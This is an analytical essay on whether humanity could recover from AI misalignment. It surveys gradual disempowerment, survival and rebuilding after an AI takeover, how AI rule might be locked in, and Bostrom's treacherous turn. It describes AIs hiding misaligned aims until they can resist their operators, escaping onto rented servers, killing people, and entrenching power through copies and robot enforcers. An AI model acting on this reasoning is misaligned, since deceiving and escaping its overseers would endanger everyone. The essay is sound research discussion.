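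They also assume that organisations will wait for evidence of reliability. In April 2025 they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, and said the adoption rate was worth continuing to watch. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), says that by December 2026 AI was rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of critical infrastructure in the United States, and that adoption was outpacing people's ability to guard against the risks. This counts against the assumption that organisations will wait, though it doesn't show that a disaster is coming.

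Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. They also admit that a single AI agent in charge of almost every consumer device could cause a catastrophic loss of data, so they want power over AI spread widely, partly through open models that anyone can use. This directly conflicts with the advice of people who fear superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that open models might release an uncontrollable superintelligence, if one is possible, but restricting AI to a few companies would create the concentration of power they fear most.

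Their more recent position is less reassuring for anyone who expects society to cope without special effort. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, although in their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. They still think that human and organisational change will set the pace at which AI transforms society, but they want serious reforms to institutions. They also call resilience the most neglected of the defences against AI risks and, if they are right, society cannot yet count on it to absorb the harm.

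Slow institutions also restrain an AI only if it has to work through them. A regulator can make a drug company wait years for clinical trials, no matter which AI designed the drug, but an AI that has escaped onto rented servers doesn't need the regulator's approval to act.

### What the laboratories say they are aiming for

Two leading AI companies have said that they want mistakes to remain correctable. One of them, OpenAI, argued in 2023 for releasing less powerful versions of its technology first, so that it could learn and adapt and minimize "one shot to get it right" scenarios. This approach, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment, is a practical version of Christiano's argument. It has the same limits, because the company learns from a release only about failures that the weaker version has and that someone notices.

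Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the model should think and behave. Anthropic writes in it that the company is unlikely to navigate the transition to powerful AI perfectly, and wants at least to be in a good position to correct its mistakes. It therefore asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, as insurance in case training has given the model bad values. This insurance helps only if training instils the commitment to oversight even when it fails to instil good values. If the same flaw in training spoils both, Anthropic loses its means of correcting the model, as NASA did with Viking.

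### If progress is sudden or failures stay hidden

MacAskill's series of steps depends most heavily on gradual progress. Each AI has to be close enough to the next for people to use it as a guide and an assistant, and a single large jump could leave them with assistants that can't follow what the new model is doing. Christiano's experiments would still be possible before a jump, but their results would be a worse guide to what came after. Christiano has never ruled out such a jump. According to Bensinger, he gave a 30 per cent chance of a very rapid takeoff in 2018. In 2022 he said that he might raise this to 50 per cent if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics, and he lost the bet. MacAskill's best guess is a milder acceleration, with one year bringing three to five years' worth of progress at current rates once AI fully automates AI research, but he gives a 10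 to 20 per cent chance to something much larger.

Avoiding a unilateral advantage requires that no AI get too far ahead of everything else. Rapid progress shared by many developers might keep power fairly evenly spread, although their AIs could hold a coordinated advantage. If one developer's AI jumped ahead alone, the other AIs might be unable to hold it back.

Other arguments depend on people noticing the failures. Someone has to catch Marks's clumsy deceivers and see the paperclip robot steal, and people can correct a series of separate escapes only if they notice each one. Research on deception depends less on this, because researchers can deliberately train a deceptive model and practise detecting it. Some defences that Narayanan and Kapoor favour don't depend on it at all. An AI without access to a bank's payment system can't empty the accounts, even if nobody suspects it, and a company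 with an offline backup can restore its data without knowing why the data disappeared.

Finally, suppose that one AI jumps far ahead and hides the fact. Its developers would learn nothing from its failures, and its good record would mislead everyone who relied on it. People would have only the barriers they had already built, which were designed for weaker AIs. Carlsmith's point about probability would still hold, because an AI that could take over might not want to, but that makes the failure less likely, not easier to recover from.

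## The view that control can be lost without any single failure

Yudkowsky and most of his critics argue about a single event in which an AI tries to take over and people either stop it or fail to. Some researchers think people could lose control of their future without any such event. Companies, governments and individuals would hand one task after another to AI, each time for a good reason and with the option of taking it back. Eventually they would have handed over too much to take back, even if no AI had ever tried to seize power.

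Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, gave this process its name. They think it could permanently disempower humanity.

### Why institutions serve people

People steer their institutions partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that institutions need people. No economy, state or culture has ever been able to run without people, so each has had to keep them alive and reasonably willing to take part. This influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an institution without it.

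In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Companies therefore mostly make things that people want, using people's work. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, wages shrink, and so does the consumer spending that guides what companies make.

Governments need people as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, which gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. They also need consent, because police officers can refuse orders and crowds can revolt. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less, and tend to be less responsive to them. AI could give any government a similar income and machines to do its policing. Oil states are only a partial precedent, because they still need people to staff their armies.

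The same reasoning applies to culture. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AIs could keep such an ideology going without any human followers.

People might try to use one institution to repair another, for instance by taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income. That would replace lost wages, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies could meanwhile spend their AI profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. A country that held back on adopting AI would keep more human influence at home but lose influence abroad. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible, even if people stayed rich. In their worse scenario, AIs outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

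*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and will never again have a realistic way to restore it. Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that influence would shrink, but a weaker one that it could never recover, because that depends on how strongly losses of influence in the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another, which they don't estimate.

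### Slow decline with and without a final collapse

Much of this idea goes back to the first half of Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. Christiano expected AI to become very good at improving whatever people can measure. A police force that uses it to reduce reported crime might end up hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. For a while, people would notice such problems, choose better measures and ban the worst abuses. But as the systems grew more complex, people would need AI to fix these problems too, and would have to train that AI on something measurable. Christiano wrote that there may never be a "discrete point where consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails".

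The scenario in the essay's second half ends more abruptly. Some AIs seek influence for themselves and behave well as long as that helps them gain it. Society eventually depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together, and a war or serious cyberattack sets off such a collapse.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) defines both sides of this contrast. The decisive hypothesis is that the danger comes from an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse. The trigger can be modest. A cyberattack that a healthy country would recover from in a week might bring down one whose people had already stopped trusting its banks and courts. Preventing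 that attack would still have left the country vulnerable to the next one, although investigators would naturally blame the attack for the collapse.

Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk still ends with a collapse that everyone would notice. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose the last of their influence without a collapse, even while the economy is booming.

### What recovery requires at each level

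The usual definitions of loss of control are also hard to apply when there is no single event. Apollo's taxonomy, for example, classifies an outcome partly by how hard it is to contain, and here there may be no event to contain. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by defining control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, so people can lose control without any AI gaining it.

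They stress that such losses are common and that people usually recover by falling back on a broader goal. A tourist who misses a flight can take a later one and save the holiday. The *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg opened five. Even then, with enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, most of the passengers would probably have reached New York.

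Chin and colleagues apply this to individuals, to organised groups such as companies and governments, and to humanity as a whole. They argue that a loss of control to AI is recoverable only if, at every level that matters, there are systems that can absorb the failure, reset and rebuild. Humanity has always relied on many institutions that fail for unrelated reasons, so some keep working when others break. AI may be eroding that protection. In late 2025, three companies accounted for an estimated 88 per cent of businesses' use of large language models through developer interfaces. Chin and colleagues support their condition with examples rather than measurements, so readers can learn from it what to preserve, but not how much is enough.

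A person can become dependent on an AI without ever deciding to. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models someone who is always free to ignore an AI's advice. At any time, a share *ε* of the person's behaviour follows the advice, and the remaining 1 − *ε* follows their own inclinations. Following the advice today raises *ε* tomorrow. If, for illustration, *ε* starts at 10 per cent and the person's own share shrinks by 5 per cent each month, no month changes the balance by more than 4.5 percentage points, but after five years only about 4 per cent of the person's behaviour is still their own. The person may not feel this as a loss, because what they want has been changing too.

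### How a benefits office could pass the point of return

Imagine a national office that decides who receives disability benefits. At first, an AI sorts the claims and drafts decisions, and caseworkers check and sign them. If the drafts are bad, the office can switch the AI off, and the queue gets longer. Later, the office lets the AI decide routine claims alone and stops replacing caseworkers who leave.

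Even that step is fairly easy to undo. The payments company Klarna reported that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents, resolving routine queries in under two minutes instead of eleven. The company cut back on hiring, found that service had deteriorated, especially in unusual cases, and started hiring again. It could do this because people still knew how to do the job.

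Reversing course becomes hard once few people can do the work without the AI. After ten years, the remaining caseworkers approve what the AI recommends and have rarely assessed a claim themselves. Few students train for the job because they expect it to disappear. In one experiment that Chin and colleagues describe, people worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. They solved 57 per cent of the test problems, compared with 73 per cent for people who had never had the assistant. This shows that dependence can form quickly, but not how long it lasts or whether it would be as strong in a skilled profession.

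The rest of society adjusts as well. Claimants use AI to file longer and more frequent claims, and legislators pass rules with thousands of exceptions because the AI can apply them. Switching the AI off would now stop payments that people need to buy food. A determined government could still go back, but it would have to simplify the law, train thousands of caseworkers and run both systems side by side for years.

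The office can reverse its switch to AI as long as the courts, the treasury and other ministries still work without AI, because they can supply money, staff and an independent check. If they have all switched too, a minister who suspects that the system is refusing valid claims has to ask another AI whether it is. Claimants can't put pressure on the government by striking, because it no longer needs their work. They can still elect a party that promises to bring back the caseworkers, but nobody is left to train new ones, and the departments that would carry out the order run on the same AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes this end state, in which people keep their voting rights and formal authority after actual power has moved elsewhere.

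Evidence supports the early steps, but the last one is an inference that assumes nobody keeps human skills in reserve. Chin and colleagues recommend giving AI more responsibility only in small, reversible increments, with a plan for restoring those skills if the AI has to be removed. The benefits office could have caseworkers permanently decide one claim in twenty by hand. That would let the office return to human decisions, but it would cost money every year and look wasteful for as long as the AI performed well.

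### Whether people would notice and resist

The obvious objection is that people will see this happening and stop it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, answers the worry about disempowerment by noting that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies AI-assisted coups, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that a slow problem is easier to understand and correct than a sudden one. He would therefore leave much of the work until the problem begins to appear.

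A Dutch scandal gives this view some support. Between 2013 and 2019, the Dutch authorities used AI to pick out high-risk benefit claimants, and thousands of families were falsely accused of fraud. People found out, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. But the correction took years, even though the government fully depended on its citizens.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, include only the feedback that makes things worse and treat the public as onlookers. New technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance, from the English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812 to the American screenwriters who demanded rules on AI in 2023. AI will also spread at different speeds in the United States, Europe and China, so he doubts that all countries would slide into the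 same condition together.

He is right that a smooth, unopposed decline is unlikely. But resistance also has to succeed, and he acknowledges that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. He also says that people whose livelihoods depend on AI could form a powerful bloc to defend it, though he finds organised opposition equally plausible. Differences between countries would help more, since a country that kept its human institutions could help others rebuild theirs. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such a country could keep up economically. They reply to the point about voting that votes carry weight partly because governments need the voters, so the remedy weakens as governments need them less. That is a good reason to act early, but it gives little reason to think that early action would fail.

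### Whether owners would stay in charge

Davidson's main objection is that if AI does all the work, the income goes to whoever owns the AI, and by default the owners are people. Even if AIs earned wages, competition among them might push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. Competition could also protect culture, because people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and others will copy those who are flourishing. In a podcast interview, Rob Wiblin put a similar point about ownership to David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors. Duvenaud replied that competition would produce a race to the bottom even if everyone had a perfectly aligned personal AI.

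Two rival teams of people and AIs illustrate the reply. The first tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The second gives the same instruction but adds that its people must stay in charge. The extra condition can only hold the second team back, so the first probably wins, perhaps with its people no longer in charge. How much this matters depends on how far the condition holds the second team back. Davidson notes that an owner can let AIs run a business without any supervision and keep the profits. If so, competition forces people to give up the work but not the ownership, and staying in charge is only a slight disadvantage.

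Davidson therefore thinks it more likely that a few people will end up with nearly all the power. In notes that he calls very rough, he guesses that everyone losing power even though alignment is solved is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. A small elite that kept control could in principle hand some of it back, so humanity as a whole would still have a way to recover, but only if the elite chose to allow it.

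### Whether aligned AI would warn its users

If developers solve alignment, the leaders of the main countries and companies will have truthful AI advisers far smarter than they are. Davidson can't see why these leaders would continue towards their own disempowerment after a clear warning, especially since there are few enough of them to reach an agreement. He also doubts that AI could stay slightly misaligned for long, because millions of AIs would be working on the problem.

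Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that each AI can do exactly what its owner asks while society drifts away from what people want. An AI that helps a company cut its wage bill, for example, has not malfunctioned. A truthful AI adviser might still point out where this leads, but only to someone who has asked for a truthful adviser. When Davidson tries to make the best case for gradual disempowerment, he imagines people who prefer AIs that flatter them and play down distant risks, and who treat warnings from those who still want truthful AI as attacks on their status. He found this version more convincing than he had expected. The objection is still strong against any scenario in which nobody understands what is happening, but it is weaker where people understand and each would lose by holding back alone.

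### What this does to the single-shot premise

The single-shot premise concerns the first serious alignment failure, but the benefits office may never have one. Every AI does roughly what the office asked of it, and for years the office could reverse any single step. Carlsmith's first critical try might pass without any AI trying to take control and without anyone noticing.

Gradual disempowerment would still leave people with no second chance, much as Yudkowsky fears. He argued that a project can be unrepeatable even when many of its parts allow retries, and this would be an example without a takeover. It also complicates the hope that slow progress gives people time to learn, because they would spend that time becoming more dependent. They might not get a warning shot either, since Christiano suggests that people who are good at catching small failures may never see a medium-sized one.

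When control is lost gradually, the number of attempts matters less than whether people use them while it is still easy to reverse course. Kulveit and colleagues think intervention is possible now, although they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, adds that the danger remains if humanity survives the faster ones. Even if developers aligned the first superintelligence on the first attempt, people could still hand over their influence in the decades that followed.

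## Surviving an AI takeover and regaining control afterwards

If misaligned AIs seize power, whether in a sudden coup or after people have slowly handed over most of their influence, people might still recover. Recovery can mean that some people survive, that the survivors rebuild a civilisation with farms, cities and industry, or that people once again decide their own future. An outcome can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

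| Outcome | Do people survive? | Do they keep or rebuild a civilisation? | Do they decide their own future? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A takeover attempt kills billions but fails | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Civilisation collapses and the AIs stop working too | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| AIs rule, and people live in comfort without influence | Yes | Yes, but AIs run it | No |
| AIs rule, and a few people live in shelters or a reserve | Yes | Only if the AIs allow it | No |
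| AIs scan people's brains and store the copies | Disputed | Only if the AIs run the copies | No |
| AIs rule for a time and then lose power | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Everyone dies | No | No | No |

Whether people get another try at alignment depends only on the last column. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats something like the third row as a likely result if developers continue as they are and soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Such AIs would need few of their resources to keep everyone comfortable, so they might do it even if they cared only slightly about human welfare.

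### Whether everyone would die

The usual argument that everyone would die assumes an AI that has all the power and is indifferent to people. Nate Soares sets it out in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). Plants and animals contain energy, and an AI that burned them could expand a little sooner. The Sun and the asteroids hold far more, but the AI could use all of them. If it builds a shell around the Sun to collect the light, the Earth freezes and people die as a side effect. People who have built one superintelligence could also build a second, and Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to kill everyone than to guard against whatever they built next.

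In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky estimates that an AI that built a shell of solar collectors around the Sun would lose about 0.000000045 per cent of the Sun's output by leaving a hole for the Earth. The same share of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to send you $77, but he won't, because his wealth gives him no reason to. Yudkowsky argues that the AI would likewise have no reason to spare the sunlight just because it could.

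People could not count on buying sunlight from an AI that had taken over. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, and optimists sometimes apply this to people and AIs. Yudkowsky replies that the theorem assumes both parties continue to exist. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was no longer always worth the cost of their hay, and many were slaughtered. An AI would keep the Earth's sunlight if it could make more with it than people could offer in exchange.

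In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, accepts much of this. He agrees that AIs with all the power and no motive to keep people alive would end up killing everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. But he thinks a very weak motive could be enough to prevent that. He estimates that moving people into shelters would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. For a patient AI that plans to settle distant galaxies, he estimates the loss at well under a billionth of everything it will eventually own.

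Christiano had made a similar point in reply to Soares in the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?* He estimated that even a moderately advanced civilisation could devote less than a trillionth of its resources to security and have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from people. If so, a tiny preference for people's survival, or for their deaths, would matter more than anything the AI could gain from their land and energy.

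That preference could come from slight kindness or from the prospect of a reward. According to *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* (2024), Christiano finds it plausible that AIs will be "somewhat nice", much as people are somewhat nice to animals. Or an AI might spare people because it expects to meet aliens who would reward it for doing so. Greenblatt also includes acausal trade, a bargain between parties who never communicate and who each act on a prediction of what the other would do.

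In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt gave a 35 per cent chance that AIs would care enough to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive. He gave a 75 per cent chance that trade would give them a reason to do so, provided that the AIs take such trades seriously and nobody pays more for a different outcome. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − (0.65 × 0.25), or about 84 per cent. Greenblatt agrees that they are correlated, so the combined chance should be somewhat lower. If even people, on reflection, wouldn't bother to rescue other people, that would be evidence against kindness in both AIs and aliens.

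Yudkowsky and Soares don't think slight concern from an AI would do people much good. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another part of their book's online supplement, they argue that the AI's other preferences would distort that concern. People who love nature might still get rid of the parasites that eat animals alive if they had the power. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humanity would probably want to change it first. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for everyone to die, or decide that all living things count nearly equally and build a paradise for nematode worms. They offer these examples as illustrations rather than forecasts, to show that an AI could care about people in a great many ways, few of which would let people live as they choose.

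One commenter on Greenblatt's notes disputed the arithmetic, arguing that someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, the commenter argued, a billionth of the galaxies an AI could reach might still be a whole galaxy, and an AI choosing between a galaxy and the Earth would take the galaxy. Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of concern. Even people who try to do the most good overall probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He conceded that an AI that cared only about how matter ends up arranged would give people nothing.

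The dispute depends on whether training tends to produce minds that respect creatures who already exist, or minds that just want as much of something as possible. Greenblatt's example shows that the first kind is possible, because people are like that, but it doesn't show that an AI is likely to be.

One weakness of the argument from trade is that the buyers might not want what people want. Some might pay more for a frozen copy of humanity than for a living one, or might want a zoo. An AI that didn't yet know who its customers were could scan everyone's brain and keep the files. Greenblatt counts that as death unless the person would accept it on reflection. Another commenter expected that most people, given their current beliefs, would see it as closer to death than to survival.

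### Deaths during the takeover

People might also die in the fighting. An AI whose position is insecure may kill people to win, or afterwards to stay in power. Greenblatt thinks a weaker AI would have more reason to do this than a stronger one. He takes some comfort from human coups, which usually kill few people. But as commenters pointed out, the leader of a coup wants a population to rule, and an AI may not need one.

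John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, doubts that people would stand by while the oceans boiled. He expects them to resist desperately, until either they defeat the AI before it has a decisive advantage or it exterminates them to remove the threat.

Greenblatt's estimates all assume that a takeover has happened. He gives a 15 per cent chance that industrial expansion then kills everyone, 4 per cent that the AIs do so because they want people dead or changed beyond recognition, and 5 per cent that the takeover itself does, for a total extinction risk of about 25 per cent. In the remaining 75 per cent of cases he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, so the expected share of deaths is 0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35), or roughly half. Levin's figure is 89 per cent. Greenblatt has since become more pessimistic and now gives a 35 per cent chance that expansion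 kills more than half of humanity, compared with about 25 per cent in his notes for the death of "a high fraction".

These estimates are guesses, and Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort". He also says that whether the chance of extinction after a takeover is 10 per cent or 90 per cent shouldn't much affect what anyone does. He is right as far as a second try is concerned, because he defines a takeover as misaligned AIs holding effectively all the power. In the 75 per cent of cases where some people survive, they therefore live under AI rule.

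### Whether survivors could rebuild

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) groups scenarios that kill everyone with scenarios that kill almost everyone. That makes sense for most purposes, but the difference is enormous for rebuilding, since about 800,000 people would remain if one in ten thousand survived.

In a 2020 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Luisa Rodriguez asked whether the survivors of a catastrophe that killed 50 per cent, 90 per cent or 99.99 per cent of people would soon die out. Some of her scenarios also included damage to infrastructure or the climate. She thought extinction was unlikely even in the worst of these cases. The survivors would inherit food, fuel and tools from the dead, which would give them time to learn to farm. They would also live in many separate groups, and only some of those would have to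 succeed. Rodriguez didn't try to estimate whether they would ever regain modern technology.

Toby Ord is also optimistic that survivors could rebuild civilisation. In *The Precipice* (2020), he points out that the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's population without bringing down European civilisation. Isolated peoples have also built civilisations from scratch at least seven times. Anyone rebuilding would know that it could be done, and would start with domesticated crops and animals and with ruined cities full of already smelted metal.

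All this assumes that the catastrophe ends. A plague dies out and the soot from a nuclear war eventually settles, and neither reacts to what the survivors do.

An AI in power would react to survivors' recovery. Soares argues that people are dangerous to it because they could build a rival, and that the danger grows as they recover. The AI might ignore a farming village, but it could hardly ignore a chip factory. Conditions on Earth might also keep getting worse, since an AI still building its shell around the Sun would leave a little less light for crops every year. Rodriguez's and Ord's findings are therefore little evidence of how survivors of a successful takeover would fare.

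They do apply if the AIs are gone. People might defeat a takeover attempt after it had killed most people. Or a general collapse might stop the power stations and chip factories that the AIs themselves depended on, as could happen in Christiano's scenario of many automated systems failing together. The survivors would have no opponent, though they would want to be careful not to restart the AIs when they switched old data centres back on.

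Civilisation might recover even if humans died out. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), William MacAskill says that if most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not develop technology and build a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years that the Earth will stay habitable. An AI takeover would probably prevent this, because the AIs would go on building a civilisation of their own.

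### Why AI rule might last

Human regimes change because rulers die, heirs want something different, officials misread orders and subjects rebel. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AI could remove these sources of change. They conclude that an institution run by AGI could competently pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

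They define a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if its long-run fate was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes are likely afterwards. This makes lock-in a matter of degree. MacAskill prefers the phrase "persistent path-dependence" because "lock-in" suggests that nobody could change the situation, whereas in the cases that worry him most, the rulers could change it at any time but never do.

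MacAskill's essay retells their argument with the example of a dominant world power that wants to enforce a constitution for ever.

1. It trains an AI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as a goal.
2. It makes every military and police robot answer to that AI, and has them watch for anyone building robots that don't.
3. It stores copies of the AI in many places, so that no single accident can destroy them all.
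4. The AIs that do the enforcing will learn and change, so from time to time it loads the original copy to check that they still have the same goal.

MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever the Supreme Court interprets the American constitution.

Misaligned AIs could follow the same procedure with their own goals in place of the constitution. Software doesn't age, and a copy can have exactly the same values as the original. MacAskill asks readers to imagine that Stalin had copied his mind in the 1950s, and that every member of the Politburo, the police and the army was a copy of him. Such a regime would have had no succession crisis and no disloyal generals, and without interference from abroad it could have lasted indefinitely.

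Rebellion from below might disappear as well. Rulers with enough technology could design the next generation, whether AIs or people, to approve of their rule, and would then hardly need to watch anyone. This is a problem for the third sense of recovery, because after a few such generations the survivors' descendants might not want to decide their own future.

New inventions have upset many old regimes, and foreign armies have upset many more. A global ruler faces no foreign armies, and a civilisation that has already discovered nearly everything has few new inventions left to threaten its ruler.

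The new rulers needn't have all this in place on the first day. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a short period of entrenchment grows into a longer one. A regime that is safe for ten years can use that time to work out how to be safe for a hundred. The best chance of overthrowing it would therefore be near the beginning.

### How AI rule might fail

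If AIs took over before robots could do every kind of physical work, they might still need people to mine copper, repair power lines and run chip factories. Those workers could strike, bargain or sabotage the machines. The AIs would also have a reason to keep them alive, and Greenblatt suggests that killing fewer people might help an AI keep human allies for a while. But Kulveit and colleagues expect this same dependence on human labor to fade as machines take over the work, and AIs that had just seized power would have a strong reason to speed that up.

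The AIs might also come into conflict with one another. A war between them could destroy the data centres and factories they all relied on, and people would gain if both sides were ruined or if one side badly needed human help. Otherwise one AI ruler would replace another. People might not survive long enough to benefit, because AIs racing each other to expand would lose more by stopping to build shelters for them. The AIs could perhaps avoid a war. MacAskill thinks two rival powers could agree to a treaty and have it enforced by AIs that both had inspected. That would require much better methods of determining an AI's goals than exist today, but AIs capable of a takeover might well develop them.

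The ruling AIs' goals might also drift. The first step of MacAskill's procedure assumes that the ruler knows how to align an AI, and a takeover by misaligned AIs would be good evidence that their developers didn't. If the AIs were no better at it, power could pass through a series of successors that each wanted something different. This is a real gap in the argument that AI rule would be permanent, but it gives people less hope than it seems to, because very few of the things an AI might come to want involve handing power back. People would have to wait for a successor that was either unusually generous or too incompetent to keep control.

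An AI that people could realistically overthrow has a strong reason to kill them, so people are more likely to survive under an AI they have little hope of overthrowing. Multiplying Greenblatt's 75 per cent chance that some people survive by a separate estimate of the chance that AI rule eventually fails would therefore probably overstate the chance that people survive and later regain control.

### Whether conquered peoples are a fair comparison

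Conquered peoples have often regained their independence, sometimes after several generations. Russia, Prussia and Austria finished dividing Poland in 1795, and Poland became independent again in 1918, after war and revolution had brought down all three empires. India became independent in 1947. In both countries, people had kept their languages and their memory of self-rule, and were ready when the empires weakened.

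Colonial empires had weaknesses that an AI might not share. About a thousand senior civil servants governed British India with a mostly Indian army, so British rule could not have lasted long without Indian cooperation. Indians could study British law and learn to use British weapons, because the two peoples were equally intelligent. Britain also had powerful rivals, and voters at home who could lose patience. The only obvious counterpart under AI rule would be rival AIs.

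Colonists who wanted land more than labour are a closer match for an AI that wants matter and energy. In Australia and much of North America, settlers displaced the original inhabitants, who have never regained control of most of what they lost. Yudkowsky mentions Native Americans because Europeans could have traded with them peacefully but may have valued their land at least as much as their labour.

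Some conquered peoples have since recovered part of their land and some self-government. They did so largely through the conquerors' courts and parliaments, once enough of the conquerors' descendants believed that the conquered peoples were owed something. People under AI rule could hope for the same only if their rulers came to care about what people want for themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is the kind of concern that is hardest to give an AI.

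## Whether misalignment failures would be either small or total

People who lost a struggle with a superintelligent AI would probably have little chance of regaining control, so it matters a great deal whether a smaller, survivable disaster would come first. Some researchers expect misaligned AIs to cause only minor trouble until one of them takes over. If they are right, the harm would be bimodal, meaning that nearly all failures would be either minor or total.

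The claim that misalignment failures would be either small or total differs from the claim that their harm has a heavy tail. With a heavy tail, extreme disasters can still happen, but medium-sized ones are more common, much as earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each extra point of magnitude. The made-up figures below show how the two claims could differ across 100,000 misalignment failures.

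| Outcome | If harm is bimodal | If harm has a heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 deaths | 99,989 | 99,790 |
| At least 100 deaths, but people recover | 1 | 200 |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 10 | 10 |

The risk of an irreversible failure is one in 10,000 in both columns. But if the failures came in random order, the chance of a middling disaster before the first irreversible one would be 95 per cent (200/210) in the heavy-tailed case and only 9 per cent (1/11) in the bimodal case. So someone can think extinction is very unlikely and still expect that, if it happened, it would come without warning.

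Forecasts can easily hide this difference. For MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*, experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm for each of 24 AI risks. The fourth level stops at a million deaths, and the fifth runs from there to human extinction. A disaster that killed two million people would fall in the same level as extinction, so the survey can't show whether the experts see a gap between them.

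### The treacherous turn

An AI that can plan has a reason to avoid causing a medium-sized disaster. If it kills 100,000 people and its developers then delete it, it gains nothing and loses every later opportunity. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom based an argument on this reasoning. He described a "treacherous turn", in which a weak AI cooperates more and more as it gets smarter, until it is strong enough to strike without warning.

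*Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) describes three stages of the argument. At first the AI can do only simple tasks, so its slightly wrong aims make no difference. Later it realises that people would reprogram it or shut it down if it acted on those aims, and it learns to hide them. Once it can take control of the world, it no longer needs to hide them. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of this debate, describes the change as a threshold in capability beyond which the AI can resist its operators.

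If the argument is right, a good record is weak evidence that an AI is safe. Suppose people think there is a one in five chance that an AI is waiting for a chance to act against them. An honest AI and one that was waiting would both pass every test, so after a thousand clean tests the estimate would still be one in five. Only a test on which the two would behave differently could change it.

The AI needn't be lying. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who reviewed Bostrom's book, notes that Bostrom also considers an AI that becomes smart enough to find new and more harmful ways of reaching the same goal. An AI whose goal is to make people smile might do so for years by being charming, then work out how to paralyse their faces into permanent smiles. Until then, it would have had no hidden plan for anyone to discover.

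### The sordid stumble

Goertzel (2015), reviewing the book *Superintelligence*, granted that nobody can rule out a treacherous turn but saw no reason to expect one. He suggested experimenting with AIs well below human level to learn when such turns happen and whether the AI's relationship with its creators makes a difference.

Goertzel gave his reasons in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He considers an AI with little computing power to spare, which people raise from below human level to human level while consistently teaching it their values through everyday dealings. He thinks acquiring these values would be much easier for such an AI than faking them, because "maintaining a web of lies rapidly gets very complicated". He compares the AI to people who move to a foreign culture and very often end up sincerely adopting it.

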